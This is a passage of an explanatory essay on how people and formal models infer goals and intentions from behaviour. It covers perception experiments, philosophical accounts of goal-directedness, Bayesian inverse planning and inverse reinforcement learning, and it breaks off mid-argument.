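The experiment was too small to show that the four unsuccessful observers had no ability to pick the right figure. An observer would need 11 right answers out of 20 to beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level. Someone able to pick the right figure half the time would score below 11 in about three runs out of five. Marken also discarded any trial on which the computer answered before the observer did. If observers were slower on the trials they found hard, this would have made them look more accurate than they were.

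The observers also had less information than the program, because they could not see the disturbances. Their errors don't show that they saw intention in the wrong figures, since they had to choose one of the three on every trial, even when they had no idea.

The man who moved the figures had proposed the theory under test, and he knew the right answers. Other people could easily move the figures instead, and this would be worth doing because observers might find some people's movements much easier to interpret than others'.

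### Chasing, courting and playing

Other researchers have found that people identify goals from movement quite well. Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, had pairs of people in Berlin play a computer game in which each steered an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. The researchers told each pair to act out one of six kinds of interaction: chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting or playing. In most of these the players had different roles, such as chasing and fleeing.

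Twelve other German adults then watched 40-second recordings and chose one of the six labels for each. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing:

| Interaction | Correct | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 88% | Playing |
| Courting | 85% | Playing |
| Following | 79% | Chasing |
| Fighting | 69% | Playing |
| Playing | 65% | Chasing or fighting |
| Guarding | 63% | Playing |

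The mistakes make sense because playing can include bits of chasing and fighting, and a quarter of the guarding clips looked like play. The viewers never confused chasing with courting, though in both cases one arrowhead approaches another.

The researchers also used a simpler task, in which participants watched 20-second clips of four of the interactions and chose between two labels for each. Forty German adults were right 80% of the time, and 23 Shuar adults from Amazonian Ecuador, who had almost no experience of using computers, were right 79% of the time. German three-year-olds did no better than guessing, while four- and five-year-olds were right a little under two-thirds of the time.

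A score of 80% with two labels is less impressive than 75% with six. If people either recognise an interaction or guess at random, 75% with six labels means they recognised 70% of the clips, and 80% with two labels means they recognised 60%. The two-label task used shorter clips, which may have made it harder.

Barrett and colleagues also paid players for being understood. They asked the players to move in a way that other people could easily categorise, while a judge in another room watched each game. If the judge chose the right label, the judge and both players each earned a Deutschmark. The researchers then kept the 24 of 240 recordings that people had found easiest to judge. In earlier experiments, they had told players how to move and had not paid them for being recognised, and viewers were right only 49% of the time.

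The real goal of the player who was "courting" was to make a judge choose the word "courting", not to win anybody's affection. The player who was "chasing" may really have been trying to reach the other arrowhead, and would presumably have turned whenever it turned. But that player also had a reason to make the pursuit obvious, unlike a detective tailing a fugitive.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could be seen as a communication task, and they tested the Shuar partly for this reason. If the players had been relying on German conventions, Shuar viewers should have done worse. Their equal scores make this unlikely, but don't rule out exaggeration that people everywhere can understand, such as creeping about on tiptoe to show stealth. The results are good evidence that people can recognise these interactions when the movers want them to, but weaker evidence that they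 can do so when the movers don't care or want to hide their aims.

### Agents with programmed goals

Pantelis and colleagues at Rutgers University created a simple virtual world in which programmed agents look for food and run into each other. Each agent is always in one of four states: attacking, exploring, fleeing or gathering food. The program determines the state, and observers have to infer it from the agent's movement, which isn't designed to communicate it.

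IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a project note from a graduate training programme at Rutgers, reports that observers in an early version of this work were 52% accurate, twice the level of chance. This is respectable given that the agents' states kept changing, but observers were still wrong about half the time. When observers invented their own categories, the changes they reported still correlated with real changes in the agents' states.

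Many of the errors were probably unavoidable. In 2014, Pantelis and colleagues described a statistical model they had fitted to the agents' true states, not to people's answers. The model's conclusions still matched the observers' answers more closely than they matched the true states. The model and the observers seem to have made similar mistakes from the same evidence, which would make sense if an agent that has just started looking for food moves much like one that is still exploring.

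Pantelis also used simulated evolution to produce agents that behaved more adaptively, and observers were better at telling these agents' states apart. An agent that is good at fleeing moves away from danger, but it may be hard to tell from an incompetent agent's movements what it is supposed to be doing.

The program that controls the pursuer can also affect the results. Most experiments on chasing use a simple "heat-seeking" rule, in which the pursuer keeps heading for its target. Ji, Ward and Green (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, programmed several different methods of chasing to find out whether people respond to the intention to chase or just to this familiar pattern. A high score in tests that use only heat-seeking pursuers could reflect either one.

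### Why people do well on some tasks and badly on others

One obvious difference is how viewers answer. A viewer choosing between "chasing" and "courting" only has to recognise the right answer, while a viewer of the rubber-band video has to think of the knot unaided. Willett and colleagues argue that open questions are closer to everyday life, where nobody supplies a list of possible intentions.

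But the format can't explain everything, because Marken's observers had only three options and mostly failed. Willett and colleagues also cite a 1990 experiment by Jordan and Hershberger in which most people made the wrong choice about someone's intention in a tracking task. Open questions don't necessarily mislead people either. In pilot experiments for *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, people described animations in their own words, and their descriptions shifted from independent movement to chasing as one shape headed more directly for the other. The pilots measured impressions rather than accuracy about a real goal, but they show that people can come up with "chasing" unprompted when the movement suggests it.

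A better explanation is that some goals show in the movement and others don't. In the recordings that Barrett and colleagues used, chasers moved at an average of 740 pixels a second and followers at 137, so an observer could usually tell them apart by speed alone. In the rubber-band video, by contrast, the shape of the volunteer's line comes almost entirely from the demonstrator. If he had drawn a circle, the volunteer would have drawn one too, while pursuing the same goal. The line shows the disturbance in reverse, so to find the goal a viewer has to compare the two pens with the knot and notice what stays the same.

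The researchers also chose their material for different purposes. Barrett and colleagues selected the clearest tenth of their recordings. Willett and colleagues used a demonstration that had already misled most viewers in a pilot study, and compared it to a visual illusion. People misjudge line lengths in the Müller-Lyer illusion, but that doesn't show how well they judge length in general. So neither 75% nor 9% is an estimate of how often people identify each other's goals in ordinary life. Spaulding reports that social psychologists have found people to be worse at this than they believe, but that finding is consistent with a wide range of rates between the two figures.

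A single video also can't show whether viewers recognised the goal or guessed it out of habit. If the volunteer had really been drawing a kangaroo, viewers who said "drawing" out of habit would have been right. Barrett and colleagues avoided this problem by showing several kinds of interaction, so a viewer who always gave the same answer would score no better than chance. A rubber-band study could do the same by filming some volunteers who hold the knot still, some who mirror the other pen and some who draw. Willett and colleagues suggest repeating the work in other settings, such as a computer simulation or a more complex apparatus.

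Willett and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing only whether people could tell one intention from another, not whether they could tell intended behaviour from unintended. The criticism partly applies to their own studies too, because viewers were told at the start that the volunteer was following an instruction and only had to work out which results the volunteer intended.

In the University of Manchester's press release, *Study reveals how little we know about each other’s intentions*, Warren Mansell, who led the work, went well beyond one video and drew lessons for public policy on smoking, obesity and gambling. He argued that if people misjudge something as simple as the rubber bands, they are even more likely to misjudge everyday behaviour, which can be more sophisticated or subtle. Everyday behaviour may well be harder to interpret in some ways, but observers usually know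 more about the person and can watch for longer than 32 seconds. They can also ask the person, as Mansell recommends that policymakers do, or interfere and see what happens, whereas the video's viewers could not question the volunteer or tug at the knot.

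## Philosophical arguments: is resisting disturbance enough for a goal or an intention?

Suppose somebody does keep tugging at the knot in the rubber-band video, and the volunteer pulls it back over the dot each time. Most people would accept that the volunteer is trying to keep it there. But a marble in a bowl also rolls back when someone pushes it, and few people think the marble is trying to do anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what the volunteer has that the marble lacks.

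### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 paper grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

The paper's best argument starts from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses a result, the glass at her lips, but not which muscles will contract or in what order. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. They thought physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action by stimulating the brain's motor areas because the current produced a movement but no purpose.

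They proposed that feedback is how the chosen result governs the movement, and supported this by describing how feedback can fail. A machine that steers towards a moving light but corrects itself too strongly will overshoot and swing back and forth more and more widely until it misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The similar failures suggest a similar mechanism. However, this is evidence about how people carry glasses, and people could use feedback to pursue their goals even if having a goal does not consist in using feedback.

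Rosenblueth and colleagues also required purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for what it does. This excludes a thrown stone, but they classed a soaring bird as passive too, because its energy comes from the air. A hawk that circles in rising air to gain height would then have no purpose in doing so, which is hard to believe.

### Persistence and plasticity

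In the following decades, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to describe the pattern of behaviour that goal-directed things share, whatever they are made of. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) sets out their two main ideas. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it corrects for disturbances along the way. A falcon is plastic because it heads for prey from wherever it is in a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey runs.

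The most exact version is Nagel's, which Tugby reconstructs in *Teleology*. It concerns a system with several parts that is in some state G, such as a human body at 37°C. One part changes in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. For example, blood vessels near the skin might widen on a cold day, so that the body loses heat faster. If the other parts change to compensate, for instance if the muscles start to shiver, and the body stays at 37°C or returns to it, the system is "directively organized" towards G. The wider the range of changes it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

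Nagel's definition does not mention purposes, and an observer can apply it without knowing how the system works inside. He hoped that scientists could in principle restate any claim about goals in such terms. His definition very nearly equates having a goal with passing a disturbance test, whereas Powers offered the test only as a method. Most of the objections that follow weaken the definition more than the method.

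### The marble in the bowl

Nagel recognised that a ball at the bottom of a bowl seems to meet his definition, because it returns when pushed in any direction. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* raises the same problem with a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point but is plainly unlike a woodpecker hunting for grubs.

One response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. It returns from anywhere inside the bowl but not from outside it, while a homing missile can correct for far more disturbance. Tugby thinks this response deserves more consideration than it usually gets, and he notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing in 1950 to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed. But James's iron filings would then differ from Romeo only in degree, and a term that covers both is little help to someone who wants to know whether a car is following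 her.

Nagel preferred to add the condition that, in a goal-directed system, the parts that compensate must be able to vary independently of the parts they compensate for. A steam engine's governor has weights on spinning arms, which spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed whatever the speed of the arms. Nobody can disconnect the marble's displacement from the force that returns it, because the laws of motion fix both.

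Marken gives a different reason in the comments on Wilson's blog post *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016). He points out that a weight on a spring does not oppose a push the way a control system does. The push moves the weight as far as physics predicts, and the weight returns only when the push ends. Similarly, a steady sideways force equal to half the marble's weight makes it settle about 27° up the side of a smooth round bowl and stay there. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps the room near 68°F while the cold night continues.

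This shows what is wrong with the marble but does not quite settle the matter, because a stiff enough spring also resists a push while the push lasts. Suppose a load stretches a spring by 10 cm. If someone fits a second spring beside it that is 99 times as stiff, the same load will stretch the pair by only 0.1 cm. The second spring has cancelled 99% of the load's effect, just as the driver with a gain of 99 cancelled 99% of the crosswind's effect.

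Unlike the spring, the driver has to perceive what she controls. If she shuts her eyes, her steering stops cancelling the wind, although her arms and the car are as strong as before. A spring has no separate sense of the load that someone could block without changing its stiffness. A test meant to exclude springs and marbles therefore needs Powers's check of covering the controlled bar with cardboard. This check also handles the hawk better than the energy requirement does, because the hawk draws its power from the air but has to sense where the air is rising.

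Bedau suggests that the difference lies in whether the outcome is good for the system. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, but a pendulum doesn't benefit from coming to rest. This criterion fits animals well, but it would exclude Rosenblueth and colleagues' torpedo, which gains nothing by hitting a ship.

### Seeking what does not exist

The philosopher Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 definitions by Rosenblueth and colleagues were too loose. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, so an object that stays still while others move around it would count as behaving. In a second paper that year, Taylor raised a problem that has proved harder to answer and that Israel Scheffler later developed.

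A chemist may spend years searching for an element that does not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a system needs "signals from the goal" to direct its behaviour, but a non-existent element sends no signals. Plasticity, the ability to reach a goal by several routes, doesn't explain the search either, because no route leads to the element.

The usual reply is that feedback need not come from the goal itself. A thermostat set to 40°C will keep the heater on in a draughty hall that never gets that warm, because it compares the hall's temperature with a setting that exists even if the hall never reaches it. Likewise, the chemist compares each sample with her mental description of the element, and she keeps looking because none matches. Frederick Adams and other defenders of the feedback account have argued along these lines that an inner representation determines what the goal is.

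Tugby replies that this takes representation for granted. Representing something that does not exist is a case of intentionality, the property of being about something, which many philosophers regard as distinctive of minds. A thermostat has no mind, so it seems odd to say that it represents anything. And if representation has to be explained in terms of purposes, the account becomes circular.

His objection seems stronger in the chemist's case than in the thermostat's. The dial only has to fix the temperature at which the heater switches off, so it doesn't have to be *about* 40°C in any demanding sense. It is much harder to explain why the chemist's thought is about one missing element and not another, and feedback alone doesn't explain it.

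Scheffler also saw that when a system fails to reach its goal, it is hard to say which goal it has. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole, but nothing comes out. The fact that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared doesn't show that it is after a mouse, because it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't crouching there for cream.

Tugby adds a case in which the cat is after a mouse, but its owner offers it salmon just as the mouse comes out, and the cat goes to the salmon. He compares this to an electric wire with a device that cuts the power whenever anything touches it. The wire is live, though no current would flow if someone touched it. One could add "unless something interferes" to the definition, but if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition means only that the cat will catch the mouse unless it doesn't. Tugby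 suspects that no repair will work. He suggests that having a goal is a real property of the cat, and that what the cat would do in various conditions is evidence for this property but not the property itself.

This conclusion isn't a serious problem for an experimenter, because if the salmon spoils one trial, she can run another without it. But she should be careful about what she changes. Offering cream shows what else the cat would like, but not why it is crouching. A better test would disturb something the crouching seems to depend on, for instance by blocking the hole and letting the cat hear scratching behind another one. If the cat moves to the new hole, it was probably waiting for a mouse.

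She also has to allow for giving up. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that real goal-directed action must end in a way that makes sense in relation to the goal, and they count "coherent abandonment" as one such ending. A burglar who sees a formidable lock and walks away did want to open the door. He didn't overcome the obstacle, but his leaving depended on how hard the door would be to open.

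### Dennett's intentional stance

Nagel himself wondered whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he recalled that people before Newton regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He thought the same system might often be classed either way, depending on the analyst's perspective and assumptions.

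Daniel Dennett, whose term "intentional stance" appears in the title of the experiment with one-year-olds, accepts that perspective matters but denies that every interpretation is equally good. Taking the intentional stance means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. One can also predict its behaviour from its physical make-up or from what its parts are designed to do. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and extensively, the thing really has beliefs and desires, and nothing more is required.

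A thermostat qualifies as having a goal in a very small way. If we suppose it wants the room at 68°F and believes the room is at 60°F, we will expect it to turn on the heater, and it does. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines giving the thermostat more ways to sense the room and more ways to warm it. He argues that its states would gradually come to be about rooms and heat in a fuller sense, with no single moment when it became a real believer.

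The same essay has an answer to the marble example. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but we could predict this just as easily without giving it desires. Likewise, we don't need to say that a marble wants to be at the bottom of the bowl, because we can predict its motion from gravity and the bowl's shape. The thermostat is a less clear case. Someone who knows its wiring can predict its behaviour without mentioning a goal, but knowing the goal also lets us predict what a differently wired thermostat will do, which we couldn't do from the first one's wiring diagram.

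For Dennett, whether a system has a goal is not a matter of the observer's opinion. An observer is free to take up the intentional stance or not, but whether it would yield good predictions is a fact about the world. The displays with wolves and darts illustrate this. Viewers often failed to notice the stalking wolf, but anyone who had assumed it was after the sheep would have predicted its path quite well. Viewers did treat the darts in the wolfpack display as hunters, but would have been wrong to expect them to close in. On Dennett's view, the wolf was pursuing the sheep and the darts were not hunting, whatever the viewers thought.

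Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth. They could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when she places an order for shares. But if they did not see that a phone call or a letter would have placed the same order, he says, they would be missing a real pattern.

Dennett also accepts that if two accounts of what a system wants predict its behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which is right, a conclusion many philosophers find hard to accept. Holding the knot on the dot and mirroring the demonstrator's pen fit the video equally well, but pulling on a thread would show which the volunteer was doing, so Dennett can say that it was one and not the other. He would decline to choose between two goals only if no possible disturbance could tell them apart. Someone who thinks, as Tugby does, that a goal is a real property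 behind the behaviour can insist that there is a right answer even then.

### Block's stored answers

Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor and Scheffler were mainly attacking the assumption that one can ignore what is inside the system. Ned Block made the best-known case for looking inside in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), although his subject was intelligence, not goals.

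Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. For an hour its replies are as sensible as any human's, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and so that intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

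The table would be enormous. If the person could choose among only 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, it would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block thought his argument worked even if nobody could ever build the machine. An imaginary machine that responds sensibly without being intelligent is enough to refute the claim that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly.

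The same trick would work for the rubber bands. A table could list, for every possible history of the knot's movements over half a minute, the pen movement that a cooperative volunteer would make next. A device that followed this table would pass every disturbance test lasting up to half a minute. It would also pass the cardboard check if the table included entries for when the knot is hidden.

Whether this device is trying to keep the knot on the dot depends on what "trying" means. It is goal-directed in the narrow sense, because its pen moves differently when the knot moves differently, and this keeps the knot in place. An ordinary thermostat is itself little more than a table with two or three lines. A recording of a real volunteer's pen movements would not be goal-directed even in this sense, because it would not respond to a new tug. The table has no understanding of the task, since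 the people who compiled it worked out all the responses. Block's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to inferring beliefs or plans from successful resistance than to inferring a goal in the narrow sense.

The answer also depends on whether one wants a definition of goal pursuit or evidence for it. An observer who watches a volunteer correct for a long series of unexpected tugs can safely rule out a giant table, because a person has no room for one. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* agrees with Nagel that people attribute goals without being able to examine an internal program. Block's machine shows that such attributions could be wrong in principle, but it doesn't show that they often are.

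Examining a system's internal workings also has limits. Malcolm, in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, considers a complete physical explanation of why a man's body moved across a room. The explanation would not refer to whether he was going to open a window, or even to whether he walked there intentionally. An observer who had it would still need to know which of the physical states it describes, if any, was his purpose.

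### Intended results and foreseen side effects

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that people act intentionally when a "Why?" question that asks for their reason for acting applies to what they are doing. Her example is a man pumping water that poisons a household. He would reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." If he says "To fill the cistern," he answers it and gives the further intention with which he pumps.

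She also described a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket has margarine instead, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, while the detective's is in what he wrote. The shopper's list resembles a reference state, because a mismatch calls for a change in the world. A thermostat also has a reference state, but it cannot give a reason for keeping the room at 68°F.

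Michael Bratman emphasises plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday will look for ways to get to the airport and will turn down a dinner invitation for that evening. Inviting her to dinner is a kind of disturbance test for an intention she has not yet begun to carry out, though she may decline for other reasons, such as disliking the host.

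Bratman's account suggests how to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. He imagines two wartime bomber pilots. The first intends to kill the children in a school so that the terrified enemy will surrender. The second intends to destroy a munitions factory and knows that his bombs will also kill the children in the school beside it. If nothing unusual happens, the children die in both cases, as both pilots knew they would.

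Suppose each pilot hears mid-flight that the children have moved to another school. The first will change course to follow them, while the second will fly on to the factory and may be relieved. The move disturbs one result, the children's deaths, without affecting the other, the factory's destruction, and only the pilot who intended the deaths acts to restore that result. This works as a disturbance test, although Bratman did not present it as one.

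Suppose two doctors each give a patient the largest safe dose of a drug that relieves pain and causes sleep. The first wants to relieve the pain and expects the sleep as a side effect. The second wants the patient to sleep so that the ward is quiet overnight. In each case, a visitor then gives the patient strong coffee, which keeps him awake without bringing back the pain. Neither doctor does anything more. The first has no reason to act because the pain is gone, and the second can't safely give a larger dose and has no other way to make him sleep. The coffee disturbs the patient's sleep, which only the second doctor intended, but both doctors respond in the same way.

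In this case a smaller first dose might have revealed the second doctor's aim, since she could have given more if the patient stayed awake. But she may have wanted a quiet night only if it took no extra trouble. She would then have left the patient awake, even though sleep was her reason for giving the drug. The doctors differ in their reasons for what they have already done, and their later behaviour need not reveal those reasons. Someone would have to ask them, or find other evidence of what they were thinking.

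A change in behaviour can also mislead an observer. Frances Kamm gives the example of a woman who throws a party for fun. She would not throw it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her guests to feel indebted and help. If they told her in advance that they would not feel indebted, she might cancel the party. Yet she is not throwing it to make them feel indebted, and she would not try to restore the feeling if it faded. An observer who treats any reaction as resistance would wrongly conclude that making them feel indebted was her goal.

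### The test without the theory

Powers wrote in 1978 that earlier arguments about inner purposes, including his own, had failed to settle the issue because they were all qualitative. He wanted to replace them with measurement. But a person can use the test without accepting the much larger claims of his theory.

Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, present perceptual control theory as a possible new foundation for psychology. In this theory, control systems form a hierarchy. For example, a tennis player who wants to win sets lower-level aims, such as keeping the ball in court. They list the claim that disturbances can reveal controlled variables as only one of the theory's predictions. They also describe work by Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell, who studied frame by frame film of animals trying to steal food from rats and cockroaches. The animal with the food varied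 its movements to keep a minimum distance from the thief. This is good evidence that these animals control a distance, even if the hierarchy does not exist.

The test can't establish that *all* behaviour is the control of perception, however many controlled variables it finds. It can't easily refute this claim either. When a variable turns out not to be controlled, a supporter can always say that the experimenter has not thought of the right one yet, and sometimes the supporter will be right, as with Powers's participants who kept two drifting bars level. Experiments can, however, refute a specific model of a specific task.

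The psychologist Andrew Wilson makes a related complaint. He agrees that behaviour depends on a closed loop and that people reach the same end by varying means. But he objects that the theory does not specify what information is available to an organism in a given task, so its supporters can choose whatever variable makes a model fit, which he calls "an unconstrained model fitting exercise".

Wilson's main example is Marken's model of an experiment in which people turned two flags in a coordinated way by moving their hands in an uncoordinated way. The model reproduces this. But when people try to keep two such movements half a cycle apart, they tend to slip into symmetrical movement as they speed up, and the model does not. Wilson regards this slip as a hallmark of coordinated movement. He thinks the model doesn't reproduce it because Marken had the model control the angle between the flags,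 whereas people perceive the flags' relative direction of movement.

Marken replies that the theory's equations constrain it severely and that it does guide discovery, because researchers who use it know to look for controlled variables. He admits that the model doesn't produce the slip, but he doubts that Wilson's preferred model, developed by Geoffrey Bingham, could produce coordinated flags from uncoordinated hands, and he asks to see it do so. Wilson answers that published experiments already cover this. Running both models on the same task would have tested the point, but neither ran the other's model during the exchange.

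Wilson's complaint is stronger when applied to goals higher up the hierarchy. Mansell had suggested that a driver might control his speed in order to be a law-abiding citizen, so Wilson asked what sort of perceived variable "being a law-abiding citizen" is. Mansell answered that such variables are abstractions from what the senses take in, and compared them to what therapists call a "felt sense" of oneself. Wilson objected that an experimenter can find and measure the speed of a ball's image, but has no comparable way to find and measure a felt sense. An experimenter could still put the driver on an empty road with no cameras and see whether he keeps to the limit, but if he does, he may be controlling either his lawfulness or only his speed.

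## Formal models: inferring a goal from a record of actions

An observer often cannot put the driver on an empty road to see what he does, and has only a record of what he has already done. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have worked out how much an observer can learn from such a record. Their main method is *inverse planning*, which means inferring the goal that would make the observed actions most probable.

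Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express the method with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. It is proportional to the probability of those actions if that were the goal, multiplied by the prior, which is the probability the observer gave the goal beforehand. All of these probabilities depend on the surroundings. For example, a detour on the way to a goal is more probable when a wall blocks the direct path than on open ground.

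A figure stands in a corridor with a door at each end. Each step it takes goes left with probability .8 if its goal is the left door and .3 if its goal is the right door. The figure takes three steps left. The probability of that is .8³ = .512 if its goal is the left door and .3³ = .027 if its goal is the right door. If the observer thought both goals equally likely at first, the probability that the goal is the left door is now .512/(.512 + .027), or about .95.

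Baker and colleagues calculated step probabilities from a model of planning. Each step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. The agent usually takes the best step but sometimes errs. If Q(a) is the value of taking step a and then carrying on towards the goal, then

P(a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

When β is 0, the agent moves at random, and as β grows, it keeps more and more closely to the shortest path.

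### How closely the model matches people

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 viewers animations of a circle moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and viewers rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 viewers saw longer paths and judged which goal the circle had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 viewers watched a circle reach its goal and predicted its route from a new starting point.

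The researchers compared these judgements with four models. The table gives the correlation of each with people's answers:

| What the model assumes | Goal so far | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | .82 | .57 | −.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | .97 | .95 | .54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | .93 | .58 | .96 |
| The goal is whatever the circle last moved towards | .96 | .91 | .54 |

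The model in the last row involves hardly any reasoning about plans, yet it does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. A correlation of .97 is therefore weaker evidence for inverse planning than it looks. Better evidence comes from a few clips in which the wall had a gap. The circle could have gone straight through the gap to reach goal B, but it went round the wall. Its latest steps then pointed no more towards A than towards B, so the last-movement rule gave the two goals about equal ratings. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because they remembered that the circle had not taken the short cut.

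The third experiment dealt with detours. If a commuter turns off his usual route home, he may be going to a shop or may just be wandering. An observer could fit any path exactly by assuming enough stops. Bayes' rule counteracts this if more complicated goals have lower prior probabilities. A long detour is stronger evidence of a stop than a short one, and the evidence is stronger still if the commuter passes the same shop when he comes from the office, the doctor's and the station. As the model predicted, people inferred a stop when the circle made large detours through the same place from different starting points. This pattern is James's fixed end with varying means, and an observer can sometimes find it in a record without disturbing anything.

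These correlations measure agreement between people and models about circles whose paths the experimenters had laid out, so they don't show that either was right. The model with changing goals fitted best in the first two experiments, and the model with stops along the way fitted best in the third. Later researchers applied the method to more complicated aims. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) used it to infer whether one figure is helping another up a hill or getting in its way.

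Baker and colleagues also told viewers that the circles were intelligent aliens, so viewers did not have to judge whether the circles had goals at all. The model also assumed that the circles had goals.

### A device that always steps left

An observer who drops that assumption needs another hypothesis for the figure in the corridor. The figure might be a device that always steps left, whatever is there, in which case three steps left have a probability of 1. If each of the three hypotheses has a prior of one third, the probability that the figure is such a device is 1/(1 + .512 + .027), or about .65. The probability that its goal is the left door falls from .95 to about .33, and the probability that its goal is the right door is about .02. The conclusion has changed only because the observer thought of another explanation, since the figure's movements are the same.

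Watching for longer may distinguish the goal-seeker from the device, because this kind of goal-seeker makes mistakes. It would take ten steps left in a row only about 11% of the time, and a single step in any other direction rules out the device. If the observed system takes ten steps left in a row, the probability that it is the device rises to about .90. But in an open corridor, a goal-seeker that never erred would also step left every time, so no number of steps would distinguish it from the device.

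A barrier in front of the figure, with room to pass above it, would help distinguish a goal-seeker from the device. A goal-seeker will probably go up and round, which the device never does. Suppose a goal-seeker would step into the barrier by mistake one time in ten. If the figure steps into it, the probability that the figure is the device rises from .65 to about .95. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used their method to predict what an agent will do when its surroundings change in this way.

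A sceptic might reply that the figure could be a device that steps left unless it faces a wall, in which case it steps up. To test that, the experimenter would need a different barrier, such as a dead end whose only exit is back to the right. Nobody can rule out every such device, but a sceptic who invents a new one after each result has not predicted any of the results.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

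The figure might have had goals other than the two doors. Computer scientists study the general problem of inferring a goal from behaviour under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and look for a reward function that the observed behaviour would maximise. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to describe all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is the best possible. There are usually many such functions.

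One of them is always useless. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, if the reward is zero everywhere, every way of behaving is equally good, so the observed behaviour is optimal whatever it is. The condition that a reward function has to meet is also quite loose. In the derivation given by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, V(s′) is the total reward that an agent can expect from state s′ onwards if it keeps behaving as observed. If the agent takes action a₁ in state s, then for every other action a,

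Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In words, the observed action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward for the present state doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent gets it whatever it does next.

A person who always walks to the left end of a corridor and stays there may value only the leftmost square. Or she may dislike the noise from a machine at the right end, so that each square is worth a little more to her than the one to its right. Both accounts meet the condition. Closing off the leftmost square would distinguish them, because a person avoiding the noise would still go as far left as she could, while someone who cared only about that square would have no reason to.

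Ng and Russell's answer was to choose, among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour, one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero function, but it is a rule for breaking ties, and a real person's goals need not obey it. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a machine taught to drive like an expert can perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never identifies that standard. The proof assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features that the programmer already knows. The result is also little help to an observer who wants to know the expert's goal.

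In a third reply, Amin and Singh divided the ambiguity into two parts. One part is harmless, because doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what an agent prefers. An observer can remove the other part by watching optimal behaviour in enough environments, with every possible relation between actions and results. This is the corridor experiment on a very large scale. It assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which real people don't.

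### A different goal or a bad plan

Someone who fails to reach an apparent goal may have planned badly or wanted something else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish these explanations without further assumptions.

They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy π. The policy specifies what the person would do in every possible situation:

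p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π perfectly may still be unable to work out the planner p and the reward function R, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway.

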